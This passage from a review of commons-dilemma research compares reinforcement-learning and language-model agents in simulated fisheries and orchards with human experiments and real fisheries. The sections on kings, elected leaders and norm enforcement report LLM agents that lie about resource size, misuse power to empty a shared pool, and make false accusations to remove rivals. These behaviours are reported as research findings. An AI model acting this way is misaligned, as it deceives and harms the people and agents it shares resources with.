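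On the map with single entrances, the advantage of the first agent to learn eventually faded. On a fourth map, which also had single entrances but packed the apples in one region closer together so that they regrew faster, the other agents never caught up. Walls thus let the first agent to learn benefit from its head start, and faster regrowth made the advantage last.

The beam saved apples, but it also created a new dilemma, because selfish agents fired it more than was good for the group. The researchers drew a Schelling diagram comparing agents that used the beam with agents that didn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent earned more by firing, whatever the others did, so the only stable outcome was for all twelve to fire. But the average harvest was highest when seven of the twelve did not fire. Once more than five agents were not firing, each additional non-shooter helped the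 shooters and hurt the other non-shooters.

### A governor for the foragers

Agents in the sustainable foraging problem have no beam. In Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis's 2023 study of episodic neuro-evolution, groups relying on their own networks exhausted the pasture. The two researchers also explored adding "reflective governance". Payne and colleagues, who include both of them, don't report what the governing part observed or changed, or whether it prevented the collapse. They suggest giving their own learners an explicit extra layer for reflecting on what they are doing.

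By the earlier arithmetic, a governing layer would have to monitor the stock instead of the agents' energy, and impose moderate foraging by about step 103. Since the pasture can support two greedy agents out of ten, authority over the other eight would be enough if the governing layer acted from the start.

The governor would need a different goal from the agents, though. With the logarithmic reward and a discount factor of 0.99, greed scores higher than moderation, so a governor maximizing the agents' discounted rewards would choose greed for all of them. If a governor does save the pasture, that is partly because someone gave it a goal that favours the long term.

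### Laws written as code

In Rehm's fishery, called GovSim-SelfGovern, the agents can make their own rules. After each month's fishing and discussion, an agent may propose a law written as a short program. The law can cap catches, fine or expel agents, or move savings between them and a common treasury.

Software first runs the proposed law on a copy of the fishery. If the law's code fails or breaks a basic rule, such as by creating money, its author gets up to two chances to repair it. The other agents then see a one-sentence summary and a preview of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

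Rehm tested the laws in the three settings described earlier. In the first, the lake supplies more than the five agents' living costs. In the second, it just covers them if the agents save early, and in the third it eventually supports only four agents. The table shows how many groups finished the twelve rounds without anyone starving. Each figure comes from 40 groups, five for each of eight models.

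| Setting | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough with early saving | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few fish for five | 0% | 2.5% |

In the first setting, the difference is nine groups. The p-value for that comparison alone is 0.035, but it rises to 0.211 after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made, so the benefit is promising but not established.

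If laws did help, they may have done so without making agents fish less. Rehm's measure of excess fishing hardly changed, from 20.8 without laws to 19.8 with them. Laws that shared out the catch or the savings could have kept poorer agents alive. Expelling an agent also doesn't count against success, because an expelled agent isn't counted as starved.

### Why the agents voted against survival

When there are too few fish for five agents, expelling one early would leave enough for the rest. Across all three settings, bills that would immediately expel a named agent made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these bills passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

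Many of the expulsion bills were also badly designed. In the third setting, 91 of the 118 bills that named agents to expel would have removed at least two, although removing one would have been enough. Agents facing removal voted for the bills 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed voted for them 18% of the time. Only one of the 91 passed. It expelled four of its group's five members, including the bill's author, and that group was the only one of the 40 to reach the end without starvation.

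To find out what put voters off, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed when its expulsion clause would take effect. Voters approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named someone whom the law would remove immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would come in a later crisis. Two-thirds of those who saw only the summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so most of them had noticed the clause. When voters were shown the full code, approval fell to 4.2% for immediate removal and 35.4% for delayed removal.

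In a follow-up, delaying a removal affected the vote more than hiding who would be removed. A bill to remove one unnamed agent immediately passed 15% of the time. Naming the agent lowered that to 9.3%, while delaying the removal instead raised it to 55%. When the removal was delayed, naming the agent cut approval by 38.6 percentage points if the voter was the one named, but by only 5.5 points if it was another agent.

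The kind of expulsion that passes may come too late. All seven groups that first removed someone in rounds one to three finished without starvation, compared with only one of the six that waited until round six or later. These numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may have been doing better anyway.

The agents' willingness to leave also depended heavily on the prompt. When there were not enough fish for everyone, 34% voted for their own removal. Adding a sentence to the prompt about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of a fixed attitude towards sacrifice.

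Rehm tried three changes in the third setting. Letting the models reason at length raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all eleven successful groups had shrunk. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the share to 15%, an increase that chance could explain. That agent enacted every expulsion bill, but these groups passed far fewer laws than the groups that reasoned at length.

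The third change gave each group a treasury of 100 units, and again 27.5% of groups survived. In ten of the eleven successful groups, all five members stayed. If the agents keep the lake full, they are at most seven units short per round, or 84 over twelve rounds. The treasury could therefore have saved every group, but most still failed, and their excess fishing was about the same as without the treasury.

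### Paying to punish

Rehm's agents need to agree on a penalty, but none has to give up anything to carry it out. In the original five-fisher lake, suppose one fisher is about to take an extra ton. Stopping him would give each of the other four 0.4 tons more the next month, or 1.6 tons in all. If stopping him takes time in which a fisher could have caught one ton, the four gain as a group, but whoever stops him loses 0.6 tons. Each would rather leave the job to someone else, so punishing overuse becomes a second social dilemma.

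Language models may not think of having members accept a loss to punish others. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents developed through discussion with rules that an evolutionary search developed from outside, in three simulated environments. No agent proposed such punishment in 30 discussion runs, while the evolutionary search found it reliably. The evolved rules worked better in situations that required collective action, but they performed poorly when the agents' incentives changed.

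### Leaders who can only persuade

A leader might help a group limit its harvest even without the power to punish. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. In most of their runs, eight agents shared a lake for up to six rounds. In the elected groups, four of the eight were candidates, whose instructions ranged from helping the group at their own expense to beating everyone else. Each candidate proposed a policy, and the other four agents voted.

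The winner then saw everyone's true catch, reported on it and opened the discussion. It could lie in the report but couldn't force anyone to follow the policy. Across the three models tested, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. They also caught 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader.

The averages for fixed leaders combine very different personalities, as the GPT-4o results show. The prompt in these runs encouraged agents to be honest.

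| Leader | Rounds survived, out of 6 | Total catch | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, values the group and itself | 5.8 | 221 | 0.97 |
| Fixed, puts the group first | 5.2 | 182 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, looks after itself | 3.2 | 165 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, wants to beat the others | 1.1 | 101 | 0.78 |

A good permanent leader did better than elections, and the worst kind of permanent leader did no better than having no leader. Elections helped mainly because voters usually rejected competitive candidates.

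The candidates also fished, but the presence of generous ones can't account for the whole gain in survival time. In groups with one candidate of each type, the four candidates took an average of about seven units per round, more than the 6.25 that the researchers considered sustainable. Those groups still lasted 3.9 rounds, twice as long as groups without leaders. In one case, when the prompt permitted deception and most of the candidates were selfish, the benefit disappeared and groups lasted 1.8 rounds.

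The limit of 6.25 tons per agent is too high, and a cautious leader would set a lower one. It is calculated as if the remaining fish always double, but in this version they multiply by a random number between one and three. If eight agents take 50 tons from a full lake of 100, the remaining 50 grow to only 87.5 tons on average, because any growth beyond 100 tons is lost.

### A king with nothing to gain

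*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gave one agent more power than the other three. A "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others have taken, but has the same limit of 30 dollars per round. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that is left. In a third version, the king can lie about the size of the pool before the others choose. Compared with groups of equals, the survival rate across eleven models fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie.

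A king who empties the pool early also hurts himself. If the other three each take 15 dollars from the full pool of 120, a king who takes the remaining 75 earns 25 dollars under the game's payoff formula, and the pool is gone. If he takes 15 instead, he earns five dollars from his catch and 15 from his share of what remains, and the pool refills. Over twelve rounds he would earn 240 dollars, almost ten times as much. A selfish king should therefore protect the pool until the last round and then empty it, which is roughly what GPT-4o and o3 kings did in the runs that survived.

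GPT-4o-mini kings instead took 96% of what was left, and the pool collapsed in the first round of every run. But in a separate test, all six models answered correctly at least 92% of the time that restraint yields more over several rounds. The collapses are evidence that models can misuse power even when they can work out that it will leave them with less, but weaker evidence about what happens when a ruler gains from exhausting a resource.

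The other agents couldn't talk, punish the king, depose him or hide part of the pool. In a test, o4-mini detected every false announcement, but its groups still collapsed in the game, where recognizing a lie gave the other agents no power to stop the king.

### False accusations

The agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* can report each other for breaking a fishery's rules. The program can then remove the accused agent, which earns nothing afterward. Ye and Steinhardt, who designed the simulation, made half the agents bad in one of two ways. They trained some on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to fishing. They told others to win at all costs, and in some versions also encouraged them to misuse reports.

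They compared five ways to handle a report. The scores below measure how well each way removed agents that broke the rules while keeping those that didn't. A score of 1 means it did no better than removing agents at random.

| What happens after a report | Bad agents trained on harmful data | Bad agents told to win | Bad agents told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
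| Check first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false accusers | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| Weigh reports by the accuser's record | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Weigh reports, with growing penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

Agents with harmful training mostly made accurate reports in the fishery, perhaps because removing a heavy harvester left more fish for them. The same kind of agents often made false accusations in two other simulations, where they competed for customers or attention and gained by removing any rival. In the fishery, agents told to win accused others so freely that, when the program removed everyone accused, most agents were gone within three rounds.

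In the last two systems, an agent's reputation determines how much its reports count. It starts at 2/3, and an agent with v true and f false reports has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

The program adds up the reputations of those who accuse an agent and checks the accusation once the total reaches 2/3. Under this formula, an agent that alternates true and false reports keeps a reputation of about one half. The system with growing penalties replaces f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), so that each false report counts more than the one before. With k = 3, an agent with three true and three false reports has a reputation of 0.21, so triggering a check would take four such accusers. After ten of each, its reputation is 0.07.

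Ye and Steinhardt favour growing penalties because that system ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. But the scores measure whether a system removed the right agents, not whether the fish survived. In the commons game, removing the wrong harvesters can also save the resource.

### What enforcement would cost

These simulations give agents different amounts of help with enforcement.

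| Simulation | Who can see overuse | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Commons game | Agents near enough to see it | The beam never fails to remove an agent it hits |
| Rehm's fishery | The program records every catch | The program applies every law |
| Elected leaders | The leader sees every catch | Nothing, unless the leader persuades others |
| Kings | Everyone gets a history of past rounds | Nobody can penalize the king |
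| Reports | Everyone sees past catches, and a language model checks accusations | The program removes the offender |

Rehm's software catches every violation, so it would need a much smaller penalty than inspectors who miss some, and the agents don't have to pay for inspections. In the five-fisher lake, a fisher who overfishes by a ton loses 0.4 tons the next month. Confiscating the extra ton makes overfishing unprofitable only if inspectors find it more than 60% of the time. If they find it only 10% of the time, they also need a fine of more than five tons for each extra ton.

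None of the five simulations allows new agents to arrive. If an agent expelled from Rehm's fishery kept fishing at night, or a newcomer took its place, the lake would have to feed as many agents as before. Members of an open fishery would therefore have to keep newcomers out as well as agree on whom to expel.

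## Comparison with human experiments and real fisheries and forests

Janssen, Ostrom and their colleagues studied people foraging in a laboratory experiment, on a grid much like the one that Perolat's agents later learned to deplete. The participants had to work out for themselves who was taking too much and whether to do anything about it.

### Five people and 210 tokens

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Ostrom and two colleagues tested 165 people in 33 groups of five. Each group shared a 29-by-29 grid that started with 210 tokens. Each person steered a figure around the grid to collect tokens, which were worth two cents apiece. Each group played six four-minute periods.

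Tokens regrow next to other tokens. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, gives the probability that an empty cell gains a token in any one second:

0.01 × (neighbouring cells with tokens) / 8

An isolated token has eight empty neighbouring cells, each with a 1 in 800 chance per second of gaining a token, so it produces a new one about every 100 seconds. At that rate, one token takes about 160 seconds to become five. If five people share the tokens equally, each person gains from sparing a token only in about the first 80 seconds of a period, while the group gains for much longer.

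Averaged over the grid, growth is fastest when about half the cells are full, as in the logistic formula. A group that let the tokens spread to that level, kept them there and cleared the grid at the end could expect to collect 665 tokens. A group that took everything at once would get only a few more than the original 210.

The researchers tested two options, chatting by text before harvesting and paying one token to take two away from another player. Groups had one or both options in three of the six periods and neither in the other three. The table shows the harvests that the researchers' regression implies for groups that began with neither option.

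| What the group could do | Tokens collected in the third such period |
|---|---|
| Neither | 269 |
| Fine each other | 263 |
| Talk | 442 |
| Talk and fine each other | 420 |

Groups that started without talk or fines emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Talk alone raised the harvest to two-thirds of the maximum, although nobody could enforce a promise. Fines alone did not help, because they didn't change how people harvested. They weren't very expensive, since about three fines per period cost a group only nine tokens.

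The reason seems to be that a fine without an explanation is hard to interpret. It might be for moving too fast, harvesting in the wrong place or having too many tokens. People who could talk mostly fined others for breaking an agreement, and those they fined slowed down. When nobody could talk, people who had paid a fine harvested like everyone else.

Groups that had talked in the first three periods kept up their harvests after the chat ended. Among groups that had been able both to talk and to fine, harvests fell, but only where people had used the fines. The researchers suggest that fining erodes an agreement. But the groups chose whether to fine, so those that did may already have had weaker agreements.

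In the commons game, the time-out beam helped the apples recover without communication. The beam removes a harvester from the map, while a fine takes tokens a person has already picked and leaves them free to pick more. The human results therefore fit the suggestion that the beam worked mainly by reducing the number of harvesters. An experiment that let people pay to freeze another player's figure for ten seconds would be a closer comparison.

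GovSim's agents also did better when they could talk, but language models seem less inclined than people to punish others at their own expense. No agent proposed such punishment in the discussions in *Internal vs. External*, whereas people used fines in half of the periods that allowed them.

### Equal shares and unequal territories

People who could talk planned where and when to harvest. In the 2013 experiments, most groups agreed to leave isolated tokens alone, and groups divided the grid into five equal parts (the four corners and the middle). Some also waited at the start so the tokens could spread. Most planned to take everything in the last 30 seconds, before the grid reset.

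In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) observed people dividing up space when they could talk face to face. (TURFs are territorial use rights in fisheries.) Participants who had been in an earlier experiment with private plots made effective rules sooner, but their rules copied those plots. Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well, and came up with a much wider range of rules.

The simulated agents in the commons game also formed territories, but those that were first to learn to guard an entrance took most of the apples. People in the talking groups had no beam to keep others out, so anyone who wanted a private corner needed the others to accept it. Equal parts are probably the easiest division to propose, and everyone can see whether a figure has crossed into the wrong corner.

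Private plots don't guarantee equal results, however. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) let people in groups of five pay to vote for splitting a shared grid into equal plots. A computer enforced the borders imperfectly. About half of the participants paid. When open access returned in the following round, groups earned more than before but divided the tokens less equally. The results didn't differ significantly between plots the participants had chosen and plots the researchers had imposed.

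### When nobody is watching

The 2013 experiments tested what happens when people can't see the whole grid. Some of the 115 students saw all of it, while others saw only a circle with a radius of six cells, or about 13% of the grid. The analysis covers 22 groups, four to seven per treatment.

In the first period, groups with limited vision collected more tokens than groups that saw everything, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.08). Janssen attributes this to conditional cooperation, the tendency to hold back as long as others do. People who can see the whole grid soon notice someone rushing and start to rush too, while those with limited vision may trust the others for longer.

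The advantage didn't last. When groups couldn't talk, those with limited vision lost about 30 tokens per period, while those with full vision lost about six, a decline too small to distinguish from chance. When groups could talk, each additional period added 52 tokens with full vision and 20 with limited vision. Groups made the same kinds of agreements with either level of vision but kept them less well when members couldn't check on each other. People were also more willing to take isolated tokens when no other player was close enough in the game to see them.

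A standard learning agent in Harvest has no reason to behave better when others are watching, unless they can shoot it or the designer rewards it for its reputation. Experiments with such agents could therefore miss much of how monitoring affects people.

Talking also takes time. Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, made some groups chat during the harvest, so anyone who typed a message had to stop collecting. Talking still increased the harvest, but by significantly less than chatting beforehand, which took no time away from collecting. This loss of time mattered more than limited vision did. GovSim's agents, by contrast, hold their monthly discussion without losing any fishing time.

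### The case for space, time and learning

Hertz and colleagues favour simulations in which agents learn to move around, because plans to wait, keep to a corner or spare isolated tokens need a game with space and time. Cooperating in such a game takes many small actions, which an agent has to learn to combine.

They illustrate this with the river-cleaning game Cleanup. If every agent eats until the apples run out and then cleans the river, the work is equal but everyone wastes time travelling. If some always clean and others always eat, they spend less time travelling but the rewards are unequal. Agents can avoid both problems by alternating between the two jobs on different schedules. Irrigators and fishers use similar rotations, but players can't work one out step by step in a game where everyone chooses once per round, at the same moment.

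Learning matters too, because agents change the problem as they get better at it. An agent that can't yet find apples doesn't need to worry about competitors. Hertz and colleagues also describe an experiment in which agents had to avoid a poisonous berry whose effects came too late for them to identify it. Marking agents that ate it, and rewarding others for punishing them, solved the problem. Adding a rule against eating a harmless berry improved the results further, because it gave agents more practice at enforcing and obeying rules. A payoff table that lists "punish" as an option wouldn't show this benefit, because its players already know how to punish.

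Realism has a price, though. A spatial simulation has many more settings than a one-number game, and its failures are harder to explain.

Simpler games can still include part of the ecology. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* reports a laboratory game in which each period's stock depends on how much people took in the period before. In its model, the dilemma disappears if the resource regrows fast enough. To succeed, groups of real people needed both favourable growth and enough members who had followed a costly rule in an earlier, separate task.

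Hertz and colleagues also concede that learning agents differ from people in important ways. Most start with random networks and learn slowly, while people bring a lifetime of experience and can grasp a new situation in minutes. No one has yet built a model with such agents that explains why talking helps people so much. Talking might build trust, create social pressure or help a group coordinate. Janssen, DeCaro and Lee (2022) have built a model of inequality and trust before, during and after communication, but its agents follow the researchers' assumptions about behaviour.

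### Forecasting what people will do

In Cleanup, learning agents penalized for deviating from the group did better when they could see how much each member had cleaned. So did people, and both improved largely by taking turns. The researchers used the penalty to model a concern for reputation, so the match supports the assumption that people have this concern, but not the idea that purely selfish agents behave as people do.

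Selfishness alone was a poor model of people on the token grid. In *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Commons Dilemma Experiments*, Janssen, Lee and Radtke (2009) identified three patterns in data from one of the experiments, and neither randomly moving agents nor greedy agents reproduced them.

Matching old data is also easier than predicting new behaviour. In one competition, modellers received the data from the original experiment and had to predict how people would behave when their vision was limited. Every model underestimated the harvest. The simplest model came closest and had also fitted the original data best.

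A simulation can be useful if it helps a researcher design a rule that works on people, even if it doesn't predict their every move. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, using a game in which a planner hands out resources from a common pool. Players can keep what they receive or return some of it, and whatever they return earns interest for the pool. If they keep everything, the pool runs out.

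1. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players.
2. A learning program then acted as the planner for these simulated players, with the group's total return as its reward.
3. The researchers tested the resulting planner on new human players.

The learned planner produced a larger surplus than the standard allocation rules the researchers compared it with, and divided it more equally. It gave out more when the pool was large, and temporarily gave less to people who had failed to return their share. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that did the same things, and players liked it better.

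This is the best evidence here that work with simulated agents can help people sustain a shared pool. But the simulated players had learned from human data in the same game, so we can infer little from the result about agents that learn only from collecting apples. The planner could also withhold resources from someone without having to enforce the decision. Fishery managers can't, because a fisher who has lost his allocation can still fish.

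### From the game to the fishing boat

Even a perfect forecast of how people play a game would not predict how they use a real forest or fishery if they behave differently there. Field researchers have tested whether they do by comparing the same people's behavior in both settings.

In a 2010 study, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld used a game to measure how many members of 49 forest management groups in Ethiopia were conditional cooperators. Groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. They also spent more time on patrol, which suggests how a willingness to cooperate can protect trees. The comparison can't rule out that living in a well-run forest group makes people more cooperative.

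Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found a similar link in 2011 among Brazilian fishers. Those who contributed more in a public goods game, and those who were more willing to wait for a larger payment, used fishing gear that let more of the small animals escape. The discount factor γ represents patience in a simulation, so this is some support for treating a low γ as a cause of overuse. But the study shows only that more patient fishers conserve more, and doesn't provide a value of γ to use in a model.

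Other researchers found no such link. Maarten Voors and colleagues reported in 2012 that farmers' contributions in a standard game in Sierra Leone did not correlate meaningfully with their contributions to a real development project. The same year, Jan Stoop, Charles Noussair and Daan van Soest published an experiment at a private fishing pond in the Netherlands. They put recreational fishers in groups whose members earned more if everyone caught fewer fish, but the fishers didn't cut back. People from the same pond did cooperate in an ordinary game with money. The researchers ruled out the type of participant and the laboratory setting as explanations, and concluded that the difference came from the activity itself.

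People who pay to spend a day fishing may enjoy catching fish more than they value a small bonus, so the Dutch result may not apply to people who fish for a living. Still, the experiment's payoffs defined a social dilemma but left out the pleasure of fishing, and a simulation's payoffs could leave out similar motives.

Juan Camilo Cárdenas replicated the main laboratory findings with Colombian villagers, and experiments in other countries have often produced similar averages. But Janssen and colleagues note that results vary much more in the field than among students, depending on the place and the people. A simulation fitted to the average could therefore be wrong about most individual villages.

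### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom compared communities that had kept a shared resource going for generations with others that had failed. She found eight general features that the lasting arrangements tended to have, which she called design principles, but no single set of rules that worked everywhere.

| Principle | Closest match in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Groups are fixed; some commons-game maps have walls |
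| Rules that suit local conditions, with fair shares of costs and benefits | Laws in Rehm's fishery can set catch limits |
| Users can help to change the rules | Rehm's agents propose laws and vote |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Programs usually record catches at no cost |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Rehm's agents could write such laws |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A language model checks accusations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* |
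| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organize | None |
| Several layers of organization for large resources | None |

Michael Cox and colleagues checked the principles against 91 studies in 2010 and found that most of the evidence supported them. This doesn't prove that each principle causes success. A thriving fishery can afford guards and meetings, so good monitoring may partly result from having plenty of fish.

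Simulations could help here because a researcher can add one principle at a time, and the two missing ones would be easy to try. In Rehm's fishery, for example, an outside ministry could cancel some of the agents' laws at random, and the researcher could see whether the agents stopped proposing new ones.

Rules that fit local conditions are harder to simulate. On some Swiss alpine pastures, farmers owe communal work in proportion to the number of animals they graze there, so those who use the pasture more also do more to maintain it. Agents in GovSim can catch fewer fish, but they have no shared maintenance work to do, such as mending paths or repairing fences.

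Janssen argues in *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources* that theories of selfish, rational users can't explain how communities manage shared resources, and that an explanation must include trust, social norms and reputation. How people respond also depends on their social and physical surroundings, so a community that copies another's rules may not get the same behaviour.

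### What the lake leaves out

GovSim's fishers receive an exact count of the fish. Real users have to estimate the stock, and von der Osten, Kirley and Miller (2017), in *Sustainability is possible despite greed*, cite evidence that uncertainty about its size encourages overharvesting. Even users with good intentions can ruin a resource if their estimates are consistently too high. Suppose the lake holds 80 tons but the fishers believe it holds 100. They take 50 tons, thinking the other 50 will double back to 100, but only 30 remain, and these double to 60. If they keep overestimating the stock by a quarter and taking what they think is the sustainable amount, the stock shrinks by a quarter each month and falls below the collapse level of five tons after ten months.

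The northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed in the early 1990s. Government scientists had overestimated it in the 1980s, partly because trawlers still had good catches. The cod had crowded together, so boats could keep finding them as the total fell. In Danassis's simulated fishery, a boat could work out the stock from its catch per unit of effort, but the same calculation would have been badly misleading for the northern cod.

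Monitoring is expensive where users can't see each other. Some Alaskan fisheries put an official observer on each vessel. Communities often save money by choosing rules that are easy to check. In parts of the Alps, villagers cut an agreed number of trees together on a set date, divide the timber into roughly equal stacks and assign the stacks by lot. Anyone who cuts a tree on another day is obviously breaking the rule, so nobody has to count the trees in the forest.

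Outside markets can change the incentive to fish even if the fish and the fishers stay the same. Suppose a boat catches 1% of the stock per day, a day at sea costs $100 and fish sell for $200 a ton. The boat breaks even when the stock is 50 tons, because it then catches half a ton a day. Gordon's argument implies that new boats will keep arriving until the stock falls to that level. If a foreign buyer offers $400 a ton, the break-even stock falls to 25 tons. GovSim has no prices, so its agents never face this pressure. Von der Osten and colleagues' model does include costs and profits, and its agents overexploited the resource when profit margins were too high.

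Users also differ in power because of where they live. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, modelled farmers along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Upstream farmers get the first chance to take water, while downstream farmers get the first chance at the fish in the lake where the river ends. Young fish can reach the lake only if enough water arrives in May, so upstream farmers can ruin the fishing by taking too much water.

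The researchers simulated farmers in the same river basin in four ways: with fixed rules, with language models and with two combinations of language models and game theory. The simulated farmers behaved very differently depending on the kind of model. Telling language models to be selfish or altruistic also had less effect than changing the payoffs in a game that an expert had helped to define. Until researchers can show which method matches real farmers, a planner who relied on only one of them might mistake a feature of the method for a fact about the river.

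The membership of real communities changes over time. Children inherit boats, and migrants bring habits from elsewhere, much as the experienced participants in *TURFS in the lab* brought the idea of private plots. Simulations in which nobody can join a group don't test whether its members can persuade newcomers to accept rules they had no part in making.

Users may also disagree about who has the right to set a limit. In *That's My Turf*, Gallier, Langbein and Vance gave groups of Indonesian fishers a recommended catch in a game. The recommendation came from a vote, a group leader or an outside expert, and nobody had to follow it. Recommendations from a vote or an outside expert encouraged restraint only at the most ethnically and religiously diverse of the three sites. In Rehm's fishery, a law takes effect as soon as it passes, so the agents can't ignore an authority they don't accept.

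An undisputed authority isn't enough either. The Canadian government controlled the northern cod fishery, but it didn't limit catches sufficiently and even subsidized new vessels.

### Lobsters in Maine

Lobster fishers in Maine have dealt with some of these problems for generations. Their rules give particular fishers permanent spots within a bay, and everyone in the area knows whose spot is whose. As Janssen and colleagues explain, a fisher who finds someone else's pot in his territory has the right to challenge its owner. He doesn't need to know how many lobsters the other person has caught.

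A foraging simulation can help to show when such territories encourage restraint. Suppose a fisher throws back a small lobster that will be worth g times as much next year, and a share m of such lobsters die or wander off before then. If he has the spot to himself and doesn't discount the future, sparing them pays only if

g × (1 − m) > 1

If a year's growth raises a lobster's value by half, a fisher who leaves lobsters to grow for a year gains as long as fewer than a third are lost. A simulation could add neighbours, theft and the time spent guarding, and show how much each lowers that break-even loss rate. It could also compare territories with a limit on traps, and show whether fishers who get the best spots come to earn more than the others.

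Territories do much less to protect breeding females. Lobster larvae drift for weeks and may settle far away, so a fisher who spares an egg-bearing female leaves most of the benefit to others. Maine law requires fishers to release egg-bearing females and those with a notch cut in the tail to mark them as breeders. A simulation could have suggested that the two problems need rules at different scales if its designer had known about the drifting larvae.

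To set an actual trap limit or minimum size, managers need facts that training with simulated apples can't supply. These include how far lobsters move along that coast, how many young ones survive, how much fishers earn, whether they would accept the rule, and which of them would lose access to grounds their families have used for decades.

Local data are also needed to judge whether existing rules work. Maine's lobster landings rose from about 20 million pounds a year in the 1980s to more than 130 million in 2016, then fell by about a third by 2024. The rules probably helped, but the sea was also getting warmer and there were fewer cod to eat young lobsters. A model with constant regrowth, fitted to these figures, would overstate how much the fishers contributed to both the rise and the fall.
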